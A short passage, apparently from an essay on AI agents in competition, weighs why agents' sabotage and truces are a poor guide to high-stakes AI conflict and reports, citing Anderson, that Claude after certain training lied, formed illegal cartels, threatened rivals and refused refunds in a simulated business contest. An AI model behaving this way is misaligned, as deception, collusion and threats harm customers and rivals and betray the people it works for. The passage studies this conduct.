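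The agents had little to lose by fighting. An agent whose process is shut down loses some work and can often start again, whereas an AI that loses a war over data centres might lose everything it has. By itself, this should make present agents quicker to fight than AIs with more to lose, because when fighting does little damage, there is only a narrow range of deals that both sides prefer to it. But these agents also had little to gain by winning, which makes them readier to concede. Since the two effects oppose each other, neither the sabotage nor the truces are a direct guide to how AIs would behave in a conflict with high stakes.

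Training also can change the results. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened its rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson expects that more competitive training could produce more conflict and exploitation, while training agents to work for a group could make them too ready to collude.
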